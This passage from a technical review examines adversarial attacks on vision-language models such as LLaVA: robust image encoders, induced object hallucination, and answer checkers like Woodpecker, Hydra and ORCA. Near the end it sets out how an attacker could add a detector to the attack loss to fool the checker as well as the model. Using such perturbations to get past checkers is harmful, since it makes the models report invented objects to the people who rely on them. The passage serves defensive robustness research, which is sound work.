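FARE lowers the mean F1 by more than nine points, almost entirely because the model misses roughly 215 more of the 1,500 objects that are present. It gives false "yes" answers, which count as invented objects, about as often as before. Sim-CLIP shows the same pattern.

By contrast, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G recognise nearly as many objects as standard CLIP, which gives them higher F1 scores than FARE, but they double the false-yes rate. For AdvXL-G, the rate is 10.7% on POPE's popular version, where the absent objects are merely common, and 17.8% on the adversarial version. Perhaps these encoders give the language model enough information to recognise a kitchen but not enough to rule out a particular kitchen object, so the model falls back on its language prior. Ranking the encoders by F1 would put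 AdvXL-G well ahead of FARE, even though it invents objects about twice as often.

### One team or two?

*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results, with mean F1 scores of 82.02 and 82.89 for LLaVA with AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, against 77.65 with FARE. The two papers should count as one piece of evidence, because all three people who wrote the 2026 study are among the six who wrote the 2025 one. Sim-CLIP's POPE scores are also identical in the two papers to the second decimal place, as are the figures for foggy, blurred and otherwise degraded photographs.

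The results from Schlarmann and colleagues do come from a different group, and they agree about FARE. Their F1 fell by 8.2 points with the stronger FARE encoder, compared with 9.3 in the 2026 study. The set-ups differed in a useful way. Schlarmann and colleagues left LLaVA's projector and language model as they were, while Malik and colleagues trained both to work with each new encoder. If the trouble were only that the language model had never met the new features, this retraining should have narrowed the gap. It didn't, so the encoder itself has probably lost the information. (The comparison is rough, since the 2026 study also retrained FARE at a higher image resolution.)

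### Why a robust encoder misses detail

Part of the loss follows from what FARE asks for. Take two photographs of a dim shelf that are identical except that one has a faint mug on it, and suppose no pixel value differs by more than 2ε. The picture halfway between them is within the budget ε of both. FARE wants the features of that halfway picture to match CLIP's features a for the shelf with the mug, and also CLIP's features b for the shelf without it. Whatever the encoder does, the squared error for at least one of the two photographs is at least

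‖a − b‖² / 4

The easiest way for the encoder to lower the loss is to stop distinguishing the two photographs. With a training budget of 4/255, this applies to anything that differs from its surroundings by up to eight brightness levels out of 255. Most objects in POPE are much easier to see than that, so this can't explain every missed object, but an encoder that learns to ignore faint differences may well miss small or textured objects too.

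Two results fit this account. First, reading text, which depends on thin strokes, suffers more than general question answering. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, the stronger FARE encoder cut LLaVA's accuracy on TextVQA from 37.1% to 27.6%, about a quarter, but only from 74.5% to 68.3% on the general questions of VQAv2. Second, adversarially trained encoders handle low contrast worse than standard CLIP does. Lowering a photograph's contrast shrinks all the differences in it, until many are no larger than those the encoder was trained to ignore. Malik and colleagues found that, between the mildest and the most severe reduction in contrast, caption quality fell by 31% with standard CLIP, 94% with FARE and 95% with AdvXLCLIP-L. The larger-scale training of AdvXLCLIP-L evidently doesn't help.

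The loss also shows in single captions. In an example from *AdPO*, LLaVA with standard CLIP describes a tray with a sandwich and french fries. With FARE it gives the vague but true caption "A table of food", and with TeCoA it reports a motorcycle in front of a wooden fence. The TeCoA caption is a hallucination on an unaltered image. It illustrates what Schlarmann and colleagues mean by distorted features, though one example can't show how often this happens.

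### What large-scale robust pretraining recovers

FARE adds a short period of adversarial training to an already trained CLIP model. The AdvXL encoders were trained adversarially from the start on image-text pairs collected from the web. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G then received further adversarial training on ImageNet classification, while AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H did not.

The step seems to reduce accuracy substantially. AdvXLCLIP-H and AdvXL-H are the same size, but LLaVA's TextVQA accuracy was 42.3% with the first and 21.0% with the second, compared with 42.9% with standard CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-H also scored slightly higher than standard CLIP on captions for unaltered COCO pictures (122.7 against 121.3), and it did better under attack than any other encoder in the table. Resistance to attack therefore requires giving up much less detail than FARE's results suggest.

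Malik and colleagues conclude that pretraining on images and text together is the critical factor, because an encoder with adversarial training on ImageNet alone did badly. But that encoder is also far smaller than the others, so the comparison mixes scale, data and training method. Comparing the two H encoders gives clearer evidence against the ImageNet step.

It is less clear that pretraining solves the hallucination problem. The best version on POPE is AdvXLCLIP-L with further adversarial training inside LLaVA. Its mean F1 of 84.80 is still below standard CLIP's 86.35, although the paper's table caption describes such training as improving the model's grounding. The paper shows this version's accuracy only in a chart, but its F1 scores set a lower limit on its false-yes rate. POPE's three versions share their questions about present objects. To reach its F1 of 87.41 on the random version,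 the model must recognise at least 77.6% of those objects, even if it never gives a false yes. Its F1 of 81.75 on the adversarial version then implies a false-yes rate of at least 12.3%, compared with 8.4% for standard CLIP. This model is the most resistant in the table, but it is more likely than standard CLIP to report a plausible object that isn't there.

Adding standard CLIP as a second encoder returns POPE scores to normal, with a mean F1 of 86.28 for AdvXL-G and CLIP together. But an attacker can then target the weaker encoder. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, the pair's caption score on attacked COCO images was 18, compared with 93 for AdvXL-G alone.

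The order of training also matters. When Malik and colleagues applied adversarial training to LLaVA with standard CLIP, average caption quality on unaltered pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still had no resistance to the strong attack. With AdvXLCLIP-L instead, the same training raised accuracy on questions about attacked pictures from 25.9% to 30.2%. Results were best with the encoder frozen. Each training batch first requires a three-step attack, so this stage needs about four times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

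### Preference training on attacked pictures

AdPO keeps the idea of changing only the encoder but replaces FARE's comparison of features with a comparison of answers. The model first describes a picture x, which gives the preferred answer y⁺. It then describes an attacked copy x′, which gives the rejected answer y⁻. The attack has no target and only pushes the encoder's features away from the original ones. The first loss is the DPO loss, except that each answer comes with its own picture:

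L_P = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x′)/π₀(y⁻|x′)) ] )

The second loss, L_A = −log π(y⁺|x′), trains the model to give the original description when it receives the attacked copy. AdPO minimises L_P + λL_A, with λ normally set to 1.

Training with a full language model would take a lot of compute, so the researchers used one with only 450 million parameters and then moved the trained encoder into larger models. They report using about as much compute as earlier methods. In LLaVA-1.5, the encoder trained at 4/255 had a caption score of 109.2 on unaltered COCO pictures and 47.8 on attacked ones, compared with 102.4 and 40.9 for FARE. The paper is inconsistent about λ. A larger value makes the model more resistant according to the method section, but less resistant according to the ablation. The first is the expected result, because L_A is the part that trains on attacked pictures.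 Under the stronger attacks that Malik and colleagues used, AdPO was nearly as limited as FARE.

*AdPO* also reports better results on hallucination but does not give the numbers in its main text. Its objective gives little reason to expect a large gain over standard CLIP. Both losses treat the model's own description of the clean picture as correct, so the training makes the model consistent but not necessarily accurate. If that description mentions a surfboard when the beach is empty, AdPO rewards mentioning it and trains the model to report it from the attacked copy as well.

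Adversarial negative mining uses the attacked picture only to get a wrong but likely answer out of the model, and that answer becomes the rejected one in preference training. An attack that weakens the visual evidence should produce the errors that a language prior encourages, so these rejected answers are harder and more useful than random ones. Fine-tuning on GHOST's pictures had a similar purpose, but it trained the model to answer no when shown the misleading picture itself. If adversarial negative mining pairs both the preferred and rejected answers with the original picture, the model is never trained to answer correctly from an altered one, so its resistance to attack may not improve.

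### Has anyone tested these encoders with a hallucination attack?

None of these tests directly measures object hallucination under attack. The POPE results above all come from unaltered pictures, and the tests with attacked pictures score caption quality or correct answers, which drop when the model leaves something out as well as when it invents something. The closest test is a targeted attack that tries to make LLaVA output a fixed sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six sentences on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 optimisation steps. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded every time with standard CLIP and never with the stronger FARE and TeCoA encoders. With only 500 steps, the attack was much weaker even on standard CLIP.

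AdPO's version of this test is closer to a hallucination attack, because some of its five target sentences are false captions, such as one about a pizza on a table. In 100 attempts at 4/255, the attack always worked on standard CLIP. With encoders trained at 2/255, it worked three times on FARE and never on AdPO, a difference that could easily be chance. With encoders trained at 4/255, it never worked on either.

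These are large reductions, but the criterion favours the defence because an attack counts as successful only if the answer contains the exact target. In one published example, the attacker tried to make LLaVA insult the user in response to a picture of horses in snow. With TeCoA, the model described a black dog standing in the snow. In another example, the model described a train as a bus at a gas station. Both count as successful defences, although the model reported things that weren't in the picture. A test for hallucination would need separate questions about the pizza, the dog and the gas station, like TokRA's four questions.

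The protection also depends on the perturbation budget. *Robust-LLaVA* reports that at 8/255, the attack produced its target sentence in 12% of attempts on FARE and in none of 75 on AdvXL-G. The 2026 study, by the same team, describes attacks on FARE at that budget as largely successful, so the two papers disagree on how large a perturbation FARE can withstand.

### Perturbing the picture at run time

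Perturbations can also correct a model without training. Visual adversarial perturbation (VAP) adds a small amount of optimised noise to the image, using an objective that rewards answers that depend on the image, rather than a false answer as in the usual attack. SHIELD, which traces many hallucinations to the encoder, attacks the image to expose the encoder's errors, then subtracts the result while the model generates its answer, much as VCD subtracts the output for a noised image.

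VAP and SHIELD both move computation from training to inference. A robust encoder runs as fast as an ordinary one, but VAP has to run an optimisation for each picture before the model can answer, and SHIELD needs an attack on each picture plus a second set of predictions for every token the model generates. This extra computation may be acceptable for a medical scan but hardly for a service that moderates millions of images.

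VAP and SHIELD may not help if someone has already altered the picture. VAP ties the answer more closely to the image, so if an attacker has altered the image to suggest a knife, VAP could make the model more likely to report one. SHIELD could have the same problem as VCD. Its own attack would push the features away from whatever the picture seems to show, including the attacker's knife, and the subtraction would then preserve the knife.

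Adding random noise may be a better way to correct an attacked picture. Malik and colleagues added noise to pictures before giving them to LLaVA with standard CLIP. The average similarity between the features of attacked pictures and those of their originals rose from 0.53 to 0.71, while the noise affected unaltered pictures much less. Caption and answer scores recovered from near zero to about the level of a model with a robust encoder. They also recovered when the attacker knew about the noise and averaged over many noisy copies while optimising, but Malik and colleagues don't claim that the defence works against an attacker who adapts fully to it. With the robust encoder, similarity was already about 0.95 and adding noise helped little.

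The same measurement suggests that noise removes much of the attacker's signal, which is indirect evidence that VCD could strengthen an attack. Malik and colleagues did not measure the scores of individual words, but a developer who expects altered pictures should probably give the model the noisy copy as input instead of subtracting that copy's word scores.

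## Checking a model's answers when the image may be altered

A developer who can't retrain a model can still add checks around it. Compressing the picture or reading a score from the model's internal state takes the least compute. Asking the same model further questions takes more, and using other models takes the most. Almost all of these checks use the same altered picture as the original model, so an attack may cause errors in the check too.

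### Compressing or rounding the picture

JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely than broad shapes, which removes part of a typical perturbation. Feature squeezing rounds every colour value to a smaller set of levels. With four bits per value, there are 16 levels, spaced 17 apart on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Rounding cancels a change of 8 about half the time and otherwise enlarges it to 17, so the average change is still 8. If a perturbation moves a value by 16, the rounded value changes about 94% of the time.

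In *Hydra*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of preprocessing on POPE questions. They used two attacks designed to make a picture match absent objects, Adversarial Illusions at 16/255 and AttackVLM at 8/255. They combined the model, mPLUG-Owl, in turn with three answer-checking methods (Woodpecker, LogicCheckGPT and Hydra). Neither kind of preprocessing raised any method's accuracy under attack by more than one point. On unaltered pictures, JPEG compression lowered accuracy by 2.7 points with Hydra, 7.4 with LogicCheckGPT and 10 with Woodpecker.

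The results for descriptions are mixed. Under the Adversarial Illusions attack, JPEG compression reduced the share of mPLUG-Owl's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 70% to 54%, but Qwen-VL-Chat's share stayed at 34%. Each figure comes from only 50 pictures. Yu, Jalaian and Bastian (2025) also report in *ORCA* that the attack was designed to get past these two defences.

### Uncertainty scores

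A model's final layer combines many internal features into a score for each possible next token. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, treat each feature as evidence for or against each token. Their conflict score is high when the same token has strong evidence on both sides. Their ignorance score is high when there is little evidence against anything:

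ignorance = Σ exp(−e_j)

where e_j is the total evidence against token j. Both scores are averages over the tokens of the answer. They add 1 to 5 milliseconds to an answer that takes 96, but they require access to the model's internals.

The study measured AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance. On attacked pictures, AUROC averaged 0.861 for the ignorance score and 0.836 for the conflict score across four models, compared with 0.717 for the best older method. For ignorance, it ranged from 0.702 on InternVL2.5 to 0.999 on MoF.

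These figures probably overstate how well the scores detect induced hallucinations. The model was asked only whether each attacked picture showed its true label, so "yes" was always correct and every "no" was an omission error. A score that was always higher for "no" than for "yes" would get a perfect AUROC. On ordinary hallucination questions, the averages were lower, at 0.761 for conflict and 0.657 for ignorance.

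Telling the model to choose "None of the above" if unsure worked badly. When Huang, Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-VL, it chose that option on fewer than 5% of the hallucination questions.

### Asking the same model again

LogicCheckGPT, a 2024 method, checks a model's answers for contradictions. It prompts the model to describe an object it reported, then to name what fits that description. If the model describes a person in the picture as wearing a brown shirt, the next question is "What is wearing a brown shirt?" If the answers don't lead back to a person, that suggests a hallucination.

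A consistency check should catch a perturbation that only makes one false answer more likely, because the model may answer other questions about the object inconsistently. It is less suited to attacks that change how the model interprets the whole image. In TokRA's dog-to-cat example, the model's answers all agreed, so a consistency check would probably not have rejected them.

LogicCheckGPT can also make a model answer that real objects are absent. On unaltered pictures from POPE's random version, Qwen-VL-Chat alone gave this wrong answer for 21 of 150 objects that were present. With LogicCheckGPT it did so for 59, although it no longer reported any objects that were absent.

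Local Perception Search relies on the same model in a different way. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Robust Local Perception Search*, noticed that a model unable to list the objects in an attacked picture could still identify a dog when asked about the left side. Their method first has the model list what it sees in the top, bottom, left and right of the picture. Then, for each sentence of the answer, the model writes several candidates and the method picks the one with the highest score:

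score = α · similarity to the list + β · CLIP similarity to the picture

They compared this with choosing by CLIP similarity alone, on 1,000 pictures altered by an untargeted transfer attack. When the attack ran for 100 steps, it raised scores from 47.7 to 49.5 on Qwen2.5-VL, from 78.0 to 80.6 on Llama 3.2 Vision and from 61.4 to 65.4 on Phi-3.5-Vision. When the attack ran for 500 steps, the gains were 0.5, 0.1 and 2.7 points, respectively.

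Even the larger gains are doubtful. Gao and colleagues say they used four candidates per sentence, but their ablation shows that the three higher scores came from six. With four candidates, the method only equalled the CLIP baseline on Qwen2.5-VL and Llama, and beat it by 1.5 points on Phi. A targeted attack would be harder for this method to handle, since the list comes from the altered picture. If the model reports a knife on the left, the search will favour sentences that mention a knife.

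### Asking other models

Woodpecker checks a finished answer against other vision models. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, divide the work into five stages:

1. A language model extracts the main objects from the answer.
2. It writes questions about them.
3. An object detector, Grounding DINO, determines which objects are present and how many there are, while a question-answering model, BLIP-2, checks their attributes.
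4. The method turns the results into a list of claims about the picture.
5. The language model rewrites the answer to fit those claims.

Woodpecker's detector seems to determine most yes/no answers. On POPE's random version, four models without Woodpecker recognised between 35% and 95% of the objects present. With it, all four recognised 77% to 79%. This helped MiniGPT-4 but lowered mPLUG-Owl's rate from 94.7% to 78.0%. mPLUG-Owl's overall accuracy still rose, because it had also been answering yes for most absent objects. If the image is attacked, the detector's robustness may therefore matter more than the model's.

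Hydra uses a language model as an agent that compares the outputs of several vision models. For a yes/no question about an object, the agent gets a description from the main model and a list of objects from a detector called DETR. If the two agree about the object, the agent answers. If they disagree, it generates questions based on the object's attributes, sends them to the main model and two others (PaliGemma and BLIP), and repeats this until the evidence agrees or it reaches a limit. The agent receives only text, so the image can influence it only through the other models' outputs.

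Yu and colleagues compared the three methods on 300 questions per test. The table gives accuracy in percent. The unprotected Qwen-VL-Chat score under attack comes from the ORCA paper.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, original | LLaVA-1.5, Adversarial Illusions | Qwen-VL-Chat, original | Qwen-VL-Chat, AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | – | 85.7 | 82.3 |
| Woodpecker | 85.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 67.3 |
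| LogicCheckGPT | 85.3 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 72.3 |
| Hydra | 93.7 | 87.3 | 92.3 | 83.7 |

The LLaVA-1.5 results use the popular version of POPE, and the Qwen-VL-Chat results use the adversarial version. Hydra was the most accurate throughout, but on LLaVA-1.5 it lost 6.3 points under attack, while LogicCheckGPT lost one. That left Hydra three points ahead, a difference of nine questions out of 300, which is too few to separate the methods without a paired comparison. On Qwen-VL-Chat, using Woodpecker or LogicCheckGPT was worse than using no check, and Hydra's advantage over the unprotected model shrank from 6.7 points to 1.3, or four questions.

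ORCA does not independently confirm Hydra's results. All three of its authors also worked on Hydra, it uses the same supporting models, and its POPE scores on unaltered pictures match Hydra's in every case the two papers share. It does add scores on adversarially altered pictures for more models. The table averages accuracy over POPE's three versions.

| Model | Original, alone / with ORCA | Adversarial Illusions, alone / with ORCA | AttackVLM, alone / with ORCA |
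|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 52.1 / 92.3 | 50.4 / 85.0 | 50.3 / 87.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 72.3 / 93.0 | 62.3 / 84.6 | 66.2 / 86.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 87.3 / 93.0 | 79.4 / 79.8 | 83.0 / 83.7 |

The ORCA paper reports an average gain of 20.11 points under attack, but that average includes the original pictures. On attacked pictures alone, the gain is 19.1 points, nearly all of it from the two weaker models. Qwen-VL-Chat gains only about half a point. ORCA is also about 33 times slower than a model on its own.

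### Invented objects and missed ones

The next table shows mPLUG-Owl's errors on POPE's random version, calculated from the published scores for 150 questions about absent objects and 150 about present ones. Each cell gives the false yes answers, then the false no answers.

| Method | Original | Adversarial Illusions | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 138 / 0 | 146 / 0 | 147 / 0 |
| Woodpecker | 14 / 24 | 14 / 53 | 8 / 40 |
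| LogicCheckGPT | 5 / 26 | about 11 / 31 | 7 / 27 |
| Hydra | 0 / 16 | 6 / 36 | 3 / 31 |

Under Adversarial Illusions, Woodpecker's yes-ratio fell from 46.7% to 37.0%. The attack was meant to insert objects, but all 29 additional errors were omissions. mPLUG-Owl on its own correctly answered yes for every object that was present, so the errors came from the checker. The perturbation most likely made Grounding DINO miss real objects. Most of Hydra's additional errors were also omissions.

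mPLUG-Owl is a poor model for testing insertion, since it said yes to almost everything before the attack. Qwen-VL-Chat is no better, for a different reason. Across POPE's three versions, its false yes answers fell from 51 out of 450 on original pictures to 31 under Adversarial Illusions and 6 under AttackVLM, while its false no answers more than doubled. The attacks made it miss objects, so these tests can't show whether a checker stops it from reporting inserted ones.

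The MiniGPT-4 results are the best evidence that a checker can help. The Adversarial Illusions attack raised the model's false yes answers from 176 to 312 out of 450. With ORCA, they rose only from 15 to 30, while false no answers rose from 48 to 109. Without ORCA, the attack also made MiniGPT-4 answer yes for more of the objects that were present, so some of its effect was a general shift towards yes. Even so, ORCA blocked most of the false reports, though it led to more omissions.

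The same trade-off appears in descriptions. On AMBER pictures attacked with Adversarial Illusions, Hydra lowered the share of MiniGPT-4's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 74% to 38%, but the descriptions also mentioned fewer of the annotated objects (45.8%, down from 64.0%). The ORCA paper leaves out this coverage score because ORCA was designed to suppress hallucinations. The attacks had little success on this test. In five of six comparisons, unprotected models hallucinated in fewer descriptions of attacked pictures than of original ones.

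Some of the published scores need checking because they are identical across different tests. On the random version, mPLUG-Owl's accuracy, F1 and yes-ratio under Adversarial Illusions equal its scores for original pictures on the popular version. Its scores under AttackVLM equal those for original pictures on the adversarial version. This could be a copying error, but coincidence is plausible because the model answered no only four times in one test and three in the other, always correctly, so few combinations of scores were possible. The first combination also appears for original pictures after JPEG compression and after feature squeezing.

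Two other results can't be right as described. Hydra's 96.2% accuracy on MiniGPT-4 with JPEG compression is impossible with 300 questions, where the nearest possible scores are 96.0% and 96.3%. The results for Qwen-VL-Chat with LogicCheckGPT on the adversarial version, 82% accuracy and a 28% yes-ratio, would require a negative number of false yes answers. The Hydra and ORCA papers also give different CHAIR scores, 3.0% and 9.3%, for what appears to be the same Qwen-VL-Chat test.

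### When the attacker targets the checker too

Yu, Jalaian and Bastian argue that their attacks are a hard test because they can transfer to the supporting models as well as the main one, but concede that the attacks may not be the strongest against ORCA. The attacks used ImageBind and UniDiffuser as stand-ins for the target, and neither paper describes adding the supporting models to the attack's objective.

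An attacker who knows about a detector can include it in the loss. DASH-OPT penalised the detector's confidence in the absent object, p_det, but an attacker who wants to fool both models would reward it:

L = −log p("yes") − λ log p_det

where λ balances the two terms. Hydra's first step may make this easier than the number of models suggests. If the main model and DETR agree on a false object, the agent accepts it without consulting PaliGemma or BLIP. Yu, Jalaian and Bastian list confident agreement on a wrong answer among the problems still to solve.

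A checker is weaker if it shares the main model's image encoder, because the attacker may not have to target it separately. In an example from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, a model describes a tank as an ambulance. A checker with the same encoder might well make the same error.

A detector of altered images may work much less well against an attacker who adapts to it. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that compares a picture with 70 general phrases about things such as animals, vehicles and food. It also measures how the picture's features change after a slight shift or blur, then passes 43 summary numbers to a small classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, the average AUROC for three attacks was 99.5% when the attacker ignored the detector and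 79.3% when the attack took it into account. On STL-10, a similar set, it fell from 98.6% to 83.8%. The set-ups differed slightly, and the attacked systems were CLIP classifiers, which can't write descriptions, but an attacker who adapts to a checker for a full vision-language model could cause a similar drop.

Even the higher figures may not be good enough for screening. In one test without an adaptive attack, Vashagh and Razavi-Far detected 92.9% of attacked pictures while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. At those rates, if one picture in 1,000 were attacked, about 98% of the flagged pictures would be clean.

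A convincing adaptive test of an answer checker would need several things:

- **A working attack.** The attack should succeed against the main model alone and against each supporting model alone.
- **The whole system in the objective.** The loss should cover every component that can change the final answer. Where a step such as rounding gives no useful gradient, the attacker needs a smooth approximation or a method that only queries the system. Where the system makes random choices, the loss should average over them.
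- **Enough effort.** The tester should add optimisation steps and restarts until the success rate stops rising.
- **Separate error counts.** The results should give false reports of the chosen object, false reports of other absent objects, and omissions, alongside the usual controls.

The test should also include objects that the detector wasn't trained to recognise. DETR detects a fixed set of classes. It is well suited to POPE's questions about common COCO objects, but it may be unable to flag a hallucinated syringe.

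Checkers need a separate test on visibly edited images. GHOST's published images would make a checker that relies on an object detector look more accurate than it is, because GHOST already used a detector to filter them. A fairer test would keep the images that fool the detector and have people confirm that the object is absent.
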